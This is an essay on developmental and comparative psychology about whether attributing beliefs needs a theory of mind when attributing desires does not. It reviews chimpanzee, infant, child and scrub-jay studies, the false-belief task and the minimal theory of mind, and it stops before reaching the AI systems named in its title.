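# Whether attributing beliefs requires a theory of mind when attributing desires does not, and what this means for animals and AI systems

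## What it means to attribute a belief or a desire

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself or others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. The entry on theory of mind in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the everyday example of seeing a woman search through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. Neither supposition alone explains the search. She would go to the car if she wanted the phone but thought it was there, and she would leave the purse shut if she thought the phone was inside but did not want it.

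Many psychologists and philosophers nonetheless hold that understanding what the woman believes takes a theory of mind, whereas understanding what she wants takes something simpler. Others reply that really understanding desire is just as demanding, or that the important distinction is between knowledge and belief. The dispute affects how to interpret experiments with young children, apes and, more recently, AI systems, and it depends on what a few terms mean.

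In the example, the onlooker is the attributor and the woman is the holder of the states. A belief represents how things are and is false if it doesn't match the world, while a desire represents how things are to be and is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Suppose the phone is on the kitchen table. The woman's belief is then mistaken, and she ought to give up that belief once she has emptied the purse. Her desire is not mistaken, and it gives her a reason to keep looking.

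A goal is an outcome at which behaviour aims, whether or not the agent represents that outcome. A seedling that bends towards a window has a goal in this sense, though few people would say it desires light. Knowing and seeing are factive states, which means that a person can know or see that something is so only if it is so. Nobody can see that the phone is in the purse while it lies on the table. Metarepresentation is representing a representation as a representation. An onlooker who has seen the phone on the table does this if they think of the woman's belief as a mistaken view of where the phone is.

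### Sarah and the first definition

The modern research began with *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* by the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978). They proposed that any creature that imputes mental states, both to itself and to other individuals, has a theory of mind. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody observes the states directly and because people can use the system to predict behaviour. Their list of the states that humans impute included knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending. They put purpose or intention ahead of all these, as the state "we impute most widely".

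Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with a decade of experience in laboratory tests. They filmed four thirty-second scenes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling, lay outside the cage, lay outside it behind a box, or lay outside it behind a box full of cement blocks. A trainer played Sarah a scene, paused it near the end, gave her two photographs and left the room while she chose, so as not to cue her. One photograph showed the actor doing something that would solve the problem, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah saw each scene six times and chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, where guessing would have given about 12. All three errors were on the scene with the cement blocks, where a chimpanzee would be strong enough to move the box without emptying it.

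In further scenes that did not involve food, an actor shivered beside a heater that was not working, tried to escape from a locked cage, or struggled with an unplugged phonograph or a disconnected hose. Sarah made no mistakes when she had to choose between, say, a key and a burning wick, and one mistake in eight when she had to tell an intact key from a twisted or broken one.

Premack and Woodruff could rule out that Sarah, their chimpanzee, was simply matching objects, since every object in the banana problems appeared in every scene. They favoured the view that she took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They also considered an alternative they called empathy, on which Sarah took over the actor's purpose and chose what she would do in his place, without inferring anything about what he knew. To test it, they filmed the banana problems again with two actors, Keith,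 her favourite trainer, and "Bill", whom she did not much like, and offered photographs of mishaps as well as solutions. She picked the solution eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she was not simply choosing what she would do herself. However, the result also makes the earlier scores harder to interpret, because an animal that picks the outcome it would like to see is not necessarily predicting what anyone will do. They tested once whether Sarah would assign different abilities to an adult and a four-year-old. The result was inconclusive because she chose the correct solution five times out of six for each, and young children can in fact do the tasks shown.

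Premack and Woodruff described the empathy alternative as "a theory of mind restricted to purpose", not as a rival to theory of mind. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes a later gloss by Premack in which the ape first asks what another individual really wants, and only then what he believes. Anyone who holds that only beliefs require a theory of mind has therefore departed from the definition that launched the field. That may be justified, but it needs an argument, and finding that chimpanzees do well with purposes and badly with beliefs would not supply one.

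Premack and Woodruff guessed that inferences about motivation come before inferences about knowledge, both across species and as children grow up. The philosopher Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, argued that this is impossible when the evidence is behaviour, because we can infer what an agent wants from its action only by assuming something about what it thinks, and vice versa. On his view, Sarah could have no thoughts about the actor's purposes unless she had some view of how he understood his situation.

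The argument is good, but it leaves room for an attributor who never considers beliefs. She could take the facts, as she sees them, to guide everyone else's behaviour, and use them to infer the purposes of that behaviour. She would go wrong only when the other agent was ignorant or mistaken.

### Why the test uses a false belief

That possibility also makes Sarah's success hard to interpret. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace the point to Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, and to other commentators on the Sarah experiment. Suppose that one animal knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees another searching for food. It may expect the other to look in the basket, and it need not attribute any belief to do so, because the chocolate really is there. An observer who relies on the facts and one who relies on the other's belief will make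 different predictions only when that belief is false.

Bennett's commentary proposed a practical version of the same idea, in which the chimpanzee sees someone turn a key while the actor is looking away, or sees someone sneak a box off behind a screen. He also wanted to replace the photographs with situations where her own best move depended on what the other agent was about to do. Her predictions would then show in how she pursued her own ordinary goals, and no one would have to guess what she took her task to be.

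In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment with children aged three to nine. Their abstract, which appears on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, describes two sketches in which a protagonist puts an object in one place and it ends up in another while he is away. PsyBlog retells the best-known version, about a boy called Maxi. The chocolate goes into a blue cupboard and Maxi goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Maxi comes back wanting chocolate, and the experimenter asks where he will look for it. To answer "the blue one", a child has to go by where Maxi still thinks the chocolate is rather than where the child knows it is.

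Children usually begin to answer correctly at about four. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, younger children consistently name the place where the object really is, as would an observer who predicted action from desires and facts alone. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) report the standard conclusion that passing the test marks the onset of robust, explicit metarepresentation.

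Passing and failing are both harder to interpret than they seem. Bloom and German stress that a child who fails may still understand that beliefs can be false, because the task also requires her to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and take the question to be about where Maxi will look, not where he should look. Three-year-olds also fail comparable tasks that don't involve belief, such as saying what a photograph shows after the scene in it has changed. Bloom and German also argue that failure doesn't show that a child lacks a theory of mind, since two-year-olds already do more to show a parent where a toy is if the parent was absent when someone put it on a high shelf.

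Children may also pass the false-belief test without attributing a false belief. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes experiments by the psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues, who added a third, red box in which the chocolate had never been. Young children then divided their answers equally between the blue box and the red one. This fits a child reasoning only that Maxi does not know where the chocolate is and so will get it wrong. With only two boxes, the same reasoning gives the right answer.

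| How the child predicts Maxi's search | Chocolate stays in blue, Maxi watching | Moved to green in his absence, two places | Moved to green in his absence, three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| From his desire and the facts | Blue | Green | Green |
| From his desire and his belief | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| From the rule that whoever does not know will get it wrong | Blue | Blue | Blue or red |

### Earlier, easier, or without any theory of mind

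Writers who contrast desire with belief often run three claims together: that children come to understand desires earlier than beliefs, that desires are easier to attribute than beliefs at any age, and that attributing desires takes no theory of mind at all. There is plenty of evidence for the first two claims, but it does not establish the third, which is much stronger.

Attributing desires can be part of theory of mind even though children learn to do it before they learn to attribute beliefs. An entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* reports that North American and European preschoolers first understand that two people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then the difference between knowledge and ignorance, and then false belief. The entry treats every step as part of theory of mind. In China, Japan and Singapore, however, children grasp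 knowledge and ignorance before they grasp differences of belief. The entry links this to what parents talk about, since Chinese parents emphasise knowing and American parents emphasise thinking. If conversation can reorder the steps, then their order is weak evidence about whether they draw on different capacities.

A child could find it easier to attribute desires than beliefs even if both use the same capacity, because the difficulty of a task depends on everything it demands, not only on the concept it tests. A false-belief question requires the child to override the useful rule of thumb that people act in accord with their desires, while a simple question about someone's preference does not.

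The strong claim also contradicts itself on Premack and Woodruff's definition. To attribute a desire is to attribute a mental state, and by having a theory of mind they meant attributing mental states in order to predict behaviour. A defender can avoid the contradiction in two ways. The first is to reserve "theory of mind" for metarepresentation, which is thinking of a representation as a representation. The claim is then about which concepts involve metarepresentation, and the defender must show that a desire, which is itself a representation of how things are to be, can be understood without thinking of it as a representation. The second is to say that young children and apes do not attribute desires, but only identify goals, meaning outcomes that behaviour tends to bring about, without representing the agent's mind. On this version, the children's success is real but does not consist in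 attributing desires, and the disagreement becomes an empirical one about what they represent.

### Attributing a state, having it, and tracking it

Whether a creature attributes beliefs is a separate question from whether it has them. In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, Bennett asks whether any nonhuman animals have thoughts and, if so, whether any have thoughts about thoughts. A dog might believe that its ball is under the sofa and want it back without considering what another dog believes or wants. The three-year-old who says that Maxi will look in the green cupboard fails to attribute a false belief to him, but her answer is strong evidence that she has her own belief about where the chocolate is.

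Experiments on attribution make the two easy to confuse because they stack one attribution on another. Premack and Woodruff were attributing mental states to Sarah in order to explain her choices, and one of the states at issue was her attribution of a purpose to the actor. Rakoczy (2012), in *Do infants have a theory of mind?*, lays out the structure in a formula:

Observer R1 [protagonist R2 (p)]

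In Maxi's story, *p* is the proposition that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, R2 is Maxi's relation to *p*, namely belief, and R1 is the child's relation to the fact that Maxi believes *p*. Rakoczy points out that researchers can ask separately whether R1 and R2 are each full belief or something simpler. Beliefs combine freely with other beliefs in reasoning, and people can normally put them into words. The states a speaker's mind uses to process grammar carry information but lack both features. An infant's sensitivity to situations in which someone is mistaken might rest on states of this simpler sort, in which case it would not be a belief about a belief.

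This limits what successful attribution can prove about the attributor. If R1 is a belief, the attributor has at least one belief, but if R1 is something simpler, correctly predicting where Maxi will look doesn't show whether the attributor has any. The same is true of a computer program that predicts Maxi's search correctly. What it takes to have a belief is a separate question, and Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that people are sceptical when anyone attributes beliefs to animals, infants or computers.

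The other half of the formula, what the attributor takes the holder's state to be, requires a distinction between tracking a mental state and representing it as that state. Butterfill and Apperly (2013) draw this distinction in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*. In their first example, Sinéad has no conception of toxins but treats foul-smelling food as dangerous. Because foul smells often go with toxicity, she can track toxicity, within limits, by representing odours. They apply the same idea to mental states with Hannah, a thief who can tell whether another person's eyes are in view and steals only when they are not. This works because people usually cannot see her when she cannot see their eyes. She can therefore track whether others see her, perhaps without any idea of seeing.

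Butterfill and Apperly say that Hannah has a theory of mind ability, an ability that exists partly because it brings benefits that depend on facts about other minds. She may still lack theory of mind cognition, which involves representing mental states as such. The difference would show in unusual cases, such as when a guard wears mirrored sunglasses. If Hannah relied only on whether his eyes were visible, she would steal while he watched, whereas someone who thought about what he could see would not.

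An attributor can track a person's desires fairly well, too, just by noting which objects the person reaches for and expecting them to reach for those objects again. But she will miss desires the person doesn't act on, such as a dieter's desire for the cake he leaves on his plate.

Researchers have often allowed only two extremes, a full theory of mind or mere generalisation over behaviour. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, calls this a false choice. It has shaped how researchers interpret later ape studies in particular. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded from such studies that chimpanzees understand goals, perception and knowledge but not false beliefs, while Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, reported that apes anticipated a mistaken search. Butterfill and Apperly propose an intermediate possibility, in which an attributor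 represents simpler, belief-like relations between agents and objects and can pass many false-belief tasks without representing beliefs as such.

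## The view that desires are understood before beliefs

Most developmental psychologists think that children can reason about what people want well before they can reason about what people believe. Schuenemann (2022) calls this the asymmetry view and contrasts it with the symmetry view, which holds that the two abilities develop together because they depend on the same capacity. The asymmetry view concerns subjective desires. A child who understands these grasps that one person may want crackers while another does not, which takes more than noticing that people tend to go for crackers.

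### Simple desire psychology

Wellman and Woolley (1990), in *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs*, argued that two-year-olds explain what people do with a "simple desire psychology". A child with this outlook thinks of a person as having an inner longing for some object or activity. If she knows that Jill wants a toy and that the toy is in the kitchen, she can predict, without attributing any knowledge to Jill, that Jill will look there. She can also predict that Jill will keep searching until she has the toy and then stop, and that Jill will be pleased if she finds it and unhappy if she doesn't.

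The same child would be unable to explain why Jill and her brother went to different rooms if both wanted the toy. Their desire is the same and so are the facts, so the child would need the idea that people act on what they believe.

Wellman and Woolley distinguish simple desires from drives. Hunger is a drive, and a banana relieves it as well as an apple does. But a banana does not satisfy someone who wants an apple, so a desire, like a belief, is about something in particular. They argue, however, that a child can think of a desire as a longing that connects a person to an actual apple. To think of a belief, the child must understand that the person represents the apple in some way and may represent it wrongly.

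The first experiment used stories about cardboard characters to test sixteen children with an average age of two years and ten months. In one story, Sam wants to find his rabbit and take it to school, and the rabbit may be in either of two places. He looks in one place and, depending on the version, finds the rabbit, a dog or nothing. The children said whether he would search the other place or go to school. In separate stories, they said whether the character was happy or sad. Thirteen of the sixteen children answered at least five of the six questions about actions correctly, and thirteen did so for those about emotions.

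The dog was there to rule out a simpler explanation, that the children thought dogs attract everybody. Another character, Johnny, wanted a dog and found one, so children who thought this would have expected him and Sam to react in the same way. The children got both characters right in 69% of such pairs when they predicted actions and 72% when they predicted emotions, where guessing would give 25%.

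A child might still have answered by imagining that she wanted the rabbit herself. Wellman and Woolley's second experiment therefore gave the characters desires that differed from the child's own. A child who preferred puzzles in the classroom, for example, heard that Betsy wanted to play with sand in the playground. In the matching belief stories, the child guessed which of two places a puppy was in, then heard that Sam thought it was in the other. Seventeen of the twenty children predicted the character's choice correctly in all three desire stories, but only nine did so in all three belief stories. Nine children passed the desire set and failed the belief set, and only one did the reverse.

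This is good evidence that children understand desires before beliefs, because the two sets of stories were so alike. The belief stories required a child to set aside only her own guess, not a fact she had seen. But the gap was modest. Children aged between two years nine months and three years three months answered 93% of the desire questions correctly and 73% of the belief questions, which is still better than chance. Wellman and Woolley think that many children begin to understand belief shortly before they turn three.

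### What children say

Children also talk about desires before they talk about beliefs. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, summarise findings by Wellman and Karen Bartsch on children's everyday speech. Some children use words such as "want" to refer to inner states from about eighteen months. Around their second birthday they mention that two people want different things, and at about thirty months they say that one person wants something that another does not.

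Talk about other people's beliefs comes later. de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, put its first appearance at around three or three and a half, and note that it is rarer. Children say "think" before then, but "I think it's a dog" may mean only "maybe it's a dog." Similarly, a toddler who says "want juice" may just be asking for juice. The best evidence that children understand desires therefore comes from remarks that contrast what two people want.

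### Broccoli and crackers

Repacholi and Gopnik devised a test for children who could barely speak. Their final sample had 81 children aged about fourteen months and 78 aged about eighteen months. Each child tried Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods, showing pleasure at one and disgust at the other. For half the children she appeared to like the crackers, and for the other half she appeared to like the broccoli. Finally she held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked the child to give her some.

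The position of the hand mattered because infants of about twelve months hand over objects that people reach for, perhaps only by following the reach. Here the child had no gesture or gaze to follow and had to use the experimenter's earlier reactions to work out what she wanted.

Of the fourteen-month-olds who saw her enjoy the broccoli and responded, 87% gave her crackers anyway. Of the eighteen-month-olds who responded, 69% gave her broccoli when she had liked the broccoli, and 76% gave her crackers when she had liked the crackers. So the older children were neither giving her their own favourite food nor just getting rid of the broccoli. About four-fifths of them did not yet have a word for wanting.

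Repacholi and Gopnik's famous study provides only thin evidence for success at eighteen months. In it, 68% of the fourteen-month-olds and 30% of the eighteen-month-olds gave the experimenter nothing. When Repacholi and Gopnik split the eighteen-month-olds at the median age, the younger half did no better than chance when the experimenter liked broccoli. The older half made errors only 8% of the time, which works out to one error among twelve children.

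The children might also have offered broccoli to see the experimenter's happy face again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that younger children did not do this, and that disgust seemed to amuse the children more than pleasure did. The first point is weak, since younger children may be worse at remembering which food went with which face. Repacholi and Gopnik also concede that toddlers may understand tastes in food before they understand desires in general. Others propose that the child thinks only that it is good for the experimenter to eat broccoli, without considering what she wants.

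Later evidence is mixed. Doan and Denison (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, treated the change between fourteen and eighteen months as real and based a training study for infants on the same task. But Hobbs and Spelke (2015) wrote that the evidence conflicts on when children come to understand preferences and desires, and some attempts to replicate the broccoli result have failed. The case for the asymmetry view does not depend on that result, because the experiments with children of about three support the view independently.

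### A scale of understanding

In 2004 Wellman and David Liu arranged comparable tasks into a scale for preschool children. The scale follows the Western order described in the previous section, starting with differing desires, then differing beliefs, ignorance and false belief. It ends with a harder task about someone who feels one emotion and shows another. De Villiers and de Villiers report that researchers generally accept this sequence but remain unsure whether a child has to complete each step to reach the next.

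Children in China go through the middle steps of the scale in a different order, but they too first understand that people can want different things. Deaf children with hearing parents in the United States and Australia follow the usual order, although some do not reach the later steps until adolescence.

The scale also shows how much the size of the gap depends on the choice of task. In the Western version, the step immediately after differing desires is a belief task in which the child does not know who is right, so she can accept that two people disagree without treating either as mistaken. A fair comparison with the broccoli task would use a belief task of this kind. The lag would then be much shorter than the gap of more than two years that writers often suggest by comparing the broccoli result at eighteen months with success on the false-belief test at about four years.

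### Why beliefs might come later

In *Executive function and the development of belief–desire psychology* (2010), Rakoczy sets out one explanation, which appeals to direction of fit. On this account, beliefs ought to be true, so people assume by default that others' beliefs are true and have to suppress that assumption to attribute a false one. Desires have no such default, because there is nothing wrong with wanting something one does not have. Leslie, Friedman and German (2004) similarly argued that reasoning about what people believe depends on a process of selection by inhibition, which develops slowly through the preschool years and beyond.

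If the default of truth accounted for the gap, children's ability to inhibit responses should be related to how well they handle false beliefs but not desires. Rakoczy measured inhibition with a game in which children had to obey a nice puppet and ignore a nasty one. In his first study, with children aged roughly three to five, scores on this game correlated at 0.53 both with false-belief scores and with scores on questions about what two players with incompatible desires each wanted. Both correlations fell to 0.35 once he allowed for age. Yet the children found the questions about desires much easier. Inhibition seems to help children cope with conflicting perspectives of either kind, so it is a poor explanation of why beliefs are harder.

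Steglich-Petersen and Michael, in *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*, add that the argument from defaults could just as well support the opposite order. If people's beliefs are usually true, attributing a belief usually means thinking of the world as one already takes it to be, whereas attributing an unfulfilled desire means thinking of a state of affairs that one knows does not yet exist. On that reasoning, desires should be harder to attribute than beliefs.

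Their own explanation is that desires do more of the work in everyday explanation. Suppose that Bob sees Sally open a cookie jar. A full explanation would attribute to her a desire for cookies and a belief that there are cookies in the jar. Bob can leave out the belief, because he believes that there are cookies in the jar himself and can rely on that:

- Bob believes that Sally desires cookies.
- Bob believes that there are cookies in the jar.

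This shortcut usually works, since most of the actions that interest a small child concern objects nearby that everyone can see.

In the reverse shortcut, Bob would attribute the belief to Sally and rely on his own desires. His wish for a cookie does not explain why Sally would get one for herself. A wish that Sally have a cookie would explain this better, but people seldom have such wishes for everyone they watch. Bob might instead regard cookies as good and assume that everyone agrees. That sometimes works, as when a football fan explains that a player shot to the right because she saw the goalkeeper go left, and takes it for granted that she wanted to score. But adults spend much of their time pursuing things a small child sees no value in. Steglich-Petersen and Michael conclude that a child would have little use for the concept of belief until she could reason about desires.

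This explains convincingly why children do not understand beliefs first. It explains less about why they understand beliefs so much later than desires, because a child who can already reason about desires would benefit from understanding beliefs straight away, if only to make sense of the occasional mistake. Steglich-Petersen and Michael offer the testable prediction that adults under time pressure, or doing another task at the same time, should neglect other people's beliefs more often than their desires.

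Another possibility, which Steglich-Petersen and Michael take from earlier work by Rakoczy and colleagues, is that children get more practice with desires, especially desires that clash. Toddlers quarrel about what to do far more than about what is true. When they play together, they have to coordinate their plans but can usually take the facts for granted. Adults also tend to mention only the desire when they explain what someone did, as in "she went to the shop because she needed milk".

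Steglich-Petersen and Michael object that children must already have some grasp of desires to negotiate over them. They also point out that families differ in how they talk, so the order should vary more than it does if practice determined it. The Chinese findings only partly support this, since the order does vary there but desire still comes first.

Grammar may also contribute. According to de Villiers and de Villiers, three-year-olds who hear that Anna told a boy to play in the garden but he went to sleep can correctly say what she told him to do. But if they hear that Anna said he was playing in the garden when he was sleeping, and are asked what she said he was doing, they answer "sleeping". In English, "want" takes the easier construction ("wanted him to play") and "think" takes the harder one ("thought he was playing"). Grammar cannot be the whole explanation, though. Rakoczy cites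 a study of German, where both verbs can take a clause with "that", in which three-year-olds could still describe an unfulfilled desire this way before they could describe a mistaken belief.

### Whether attributing desires takes no theory of mind

All these explanations give reasons why beliefs might be harder to understand or slower to learn than desires. They don't show that attributing desires requires no theory of mind, and they tend to count against that claim. Leslie and colleagues hold that a single mechanism, specialised for learning about mental states, gets children started on attributing both beliefs and desires. Bob's shortcut leaves out what Sally believes, but he still attributes a mental state to her when he takes her to want cookies. The appeal to practice also depends on quarrelling toddlers learning what other people want.

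Steglich-Petersen and Michael say that the concepts of belief and desire appear to depend equally on metarepresentation, and that their account would explain why children understand desires before beliefs even if both concepts rested on the same capacity. A person can therefore accept that children understand desires first and still think that understanding desires takes a full theory of mind.

Wellman and Woolley's account of simple desires is the best support for the stronger claim. If two-year-olds think of wanting as a longing for an actual object, they can attribute desires without metarepresentation. Repacholi and Gopnik likewise say that their task did not require children to think of anyone as representing the food. If a theory of mind requires metarepresentation, these children would not yet have one. But Wellman and Woolley do not draw that conclusion. They describe simple desires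 as internal psychological states and credit two-year-olds with a psychology, which is enough for a limited theory of mind on Premack and Woodruff's definition.

It is also uncertain whether young children think of desires in this way. The experiments show that a child could succeed with the simple conception, but she might still have a richer one. The characters also wanted only ordinary things that existed somewhere in the story, such as Sam's rabbit or the sand in Betsy's playground. A better test would use a story about a girl who wants a snowman before any snow has fallen. There is no snowman for the girl to be connected to, so a child who understands what she wants must be thinking of something that so far exists only as the object of the girl's desire.

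## The view that goals, and even some beliefs, can be tracked without a full theory of mind

On Wellman and Woolley's account, a two-year-old who expects Jill to go to the kitchen for a toy attributes an inner longing to her. An observer could make the same prediction without attributing any mental state to Jill, by noticing that going to the kitchen is a sensible way for her to get the toy. The psychologists Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance and argue that one-year-olds adopt it.

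### Actions, goals and obstacles

The teleological stance connects an action with a goal state and with the constraints of the situation, such as a wall in the way. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) argues that a principle of rational action connects these three elements. An observer can explain an action by an outcome if, and only if, the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that outcome given the constraints, which in practice usually means the most efficient way.

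Csibra and Gergely illustrate the idea with the old question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by an outcome that comes after it. "It wanted to be on the other side" explains the crossing by a state of the chicken that existed beforehand and helped cause it. Both are good answers, but only the second attributes a mental state.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants expect efficient action. They repeatedly showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a barrier. Infants tend to lose interest in a repeated event and to look longer when something unexpected happens. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test event the small circle still jumped, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

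The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. A simple interest in new movements would have made them look longer at the straight path. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that nine-month-olds responded in the same way. It also describes a control condition in which the barrier stood behind the small circle from the start, so the circle never had a reason to jump. Infants who had watched this version did not show the same pattern in the two test events.

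In the main experiment, the infants knew the goal and the new situation and could work out what the circle should do. If they are using the principle, they should also be able to infer an unseen goal from an action and its setting, or an unseen obstacle from an action and its goal. Csibra describes experiments with twelve-month-olds on both kinds of inference.

To test for unseen goals, the experimenters showed infants a big ball following a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, the big ball went round them, and both left the screen before the chase was over. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. Another group saw a longer version in which the small ball stopped. These infants looked longer if the big ball went past the small one than if it stopped beside it, although they had never seen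 the big ball catch anything.

In the test with unseen obstacles, the experimenters hid the space beneath the jumping ball behind a screen. When they removed the screen, infants looked longer at an empty space than at an obstacle. The laws of physics don't require an obstacle to be there, so the infants had reason to expect one only if they took the ball to be heading efficiently for its goal.

Csibra and Gergely point out in *Teleological understanding of actions* that a path is short or long only in relation to a destination, so the explanation that infants simply expect things to take the shortest path already assumes that they identify the goal. Infants also don't judge efficiency by distance alone. They treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and they don't expect an agent to squeeze through a narrow opening to avoid a longer detour. Their judgements can go wrong when they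 know too little about bodies, and some infants have expected a person to do something physically impossible because it would have been quicker.

Infants also take efficiency into account when they imitate people. Fourteen-month-olds who see an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead usually copy her. But when the adult was using both hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority of the infants used their heads. The others apparently took the forehead to be her best option with her hands full, so they had no reason to copy her when their own hands were free.

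### Reaching for a toy

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published a simpler experiment on goals. Nine-month-olds watched an actor reach for one of two toys placed side by side. Once they had lost interest, Woodward switched the toys' positions. The actor then reached either along a new path for the same toy or along the old path for the other toy. The infants looked longer when she grasped the other toy. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. Nine-month-olds did not look longer at the switch to the other toy when an inanimate object about the size of the actor's arm did the touching.

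Woodward's infants evidently cared more about which toy the hand grasped than about where it went. Csibra objects that they might just have noticed which toy the movement ended at, without taking the hand to move *in order to* get it. The barrier experiment is better evidence on this point, since it varied whether the action was needed.

A later study by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville combined the two ideas. A hand touched one of two transparent boxes, opened it and took out the toy inside. After the experimenters swapped the toys, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the hand went to the same box as before, suggesting that they expected it to go to the toy's new location. They showed no such expectation when the toys had been in front of the boxes, where touching a box did not help to get a toy.

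Infants attributed goals to a circle but not to the inanimate object in Woodward's study. Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants look first for signs that an agent adjusts its actions to its circumstances, and rely on its choices between objects only when such signs are missing. The circle took a detour when it had to, but nothing stood in the way of Woodward's object, so it gave no sign of adjusting to anything.

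### Why a goal need not be a state of mind

These experiments provide the strongest case for saying that goals can be understood without a theory of mind, because a goal here is an outcome, such as one circle touching another, and not a state of the agent. In *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, Butterfill and Apperly (2016) distinguish a goal in this sense from a goal state, such as an intention, that gives the action its goal. An observer who attributes only goals thinks about the movement, the barrier and the contact between the circles. These are all parts of the world, though the contact has not happened yet, so she does not have to think of anything as a representation. This avoids the difficulty with Wellman and Woolley's simple desires, which was whether anyone can understand a desire without thinking of it as a representation.

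This shows only that infants could succeed without attributing mental states. An infant who thought that the circle wanted to reach the other one and believed that the barrier was solid would make the same predictions as an infant who attributed no mental states, because that belief would be true. Gergely and his colleagues described their first results as showing that infants take the intentional stance, Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely now say that evidence of teleological understanding leaves open whether infants also attribute mental states.

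In their 1998 paper, Csibra and Gergely suggested testing this with autistic children, who often have difficulty attributing mental states. If explaining actions by goals were just a shorter way of explaining them by mental states, these children should have difficulty attributing goals too. Csibra later cited two studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as typically developing children did. This supports his view, but people who struggle to attribute beliefs may still be able to attribute simple desires.

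The teleological stance relies on the facts alone, so it gives the wrong answer about Maxi. Csibra and Gergely accept that it fails when people act on false beliefs or pretend. They propose that children then extend it by attributing imagined states of affairs to the agent, so that goals become desires and constraints become beliefs. They compare this to introducing imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take the square root of any real number. Everyday arithmetic still doesn't need imaginary numbers, and adults can likewise keep explaining actions by goals and facts as long as the agent isn't mistaken.

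On this account, children begin to attribute both desires and beliefs through the same extension of their early ability to track goals. Because the early ability concerns only goals, it does not support the view that desires are easier to understand than beliefs.

### A minimal theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly work out in detail what their proposed simpler, belief-like relations could be. They start from the problem that people need to track what others think quickly enough to hold a conversation, but also flexibly enough to argue a case in court. In *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, Apperly and Butterfill (2009) propose that a fast but limited system provides the speed and a slower one provides the flexibility.

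Apperly and Butterfill model their account on how people deal with numbers. Fourteen-month-olds who see two or three objects go into a box tend to search it two or three times, but if they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults who are prevented from counting can also judge the exact number of objects only up to about three or four. Apperly and Butterfill call this a signature limit, because it shows which system a person is using.

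To show what a fast system for beliefs might represent, Butterfill and Apperly imagine an observer called Lucky, who at first can represent only bodily movements. They then give her four principles:

1. Bodily movements form units that aim at goals. A movement has an outcome as its goal if it occurs in order to bring that outcome about. On the simplest reading, this means that movements of the same type have brought about the outcome before, and that this is part of the reason why the movement occurs now.
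2. An agent cannot act on an object unless she has encountered it. She encounters whatever is in her field, which is roughly the set of objects that are close enough, well enough lit and not behind anything opaque.
3. An agent can succeed in acting on an object only if she registers it correctly. She registers an object at the place where she most recently encountered it, and the registration is correct if the object is there.
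4. An agent acts as if an object were in the place where she registers it.

The principles only have to work often enough to be useful. They are not strictly true, since people do look for things they have never seen.

Maxi last encountered his chocolate in the blue cupboard, so that is where he registers it. With only the third principle, Lucky can predict that Maxi will fail to get the chocolate, but not where he will look. She would be in the same position as the children Fabricius and his colleagues tested with three boxes, who seemed to know only that Maxi would get it wrong. Under the fourth principle, registration is a cause of action, so Lucky can predict that Maxi will go to the blue cupboard.

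The same principles could explain much animal behaviour. When a competitor is watching, scrub-jays hide food in dark or distant places, or behind something, which would make sense if they were trying to keep the competitor from encountering it. In one experiment, jays hid some food in front of one competitor and more in front of another. When the first competitor returned, they moved the food it had seen them hide but not the rest. A jay that tracked registrations could do this without a concept of knowledge. Infants who seem to expect someone to search in the wrong place might also be tracking registrations. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that an observer who reasoned this way could behave as jays and infants do, not that jays or infants actually reason this way.

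A still simpler observer might have learned a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule also gives the right answer about Maxi. To tell such rules apart from a minimal theory of mind, Butterfill and Apperly look for effects that the rules would not easily explain. They cite a study in which jays that had stolen food hid food in view of another bird and later moved it, while jays that had never stolen did so much less. It is hard to see why a bird's own thefts should matter if it relies only on rules about how other birds behave.

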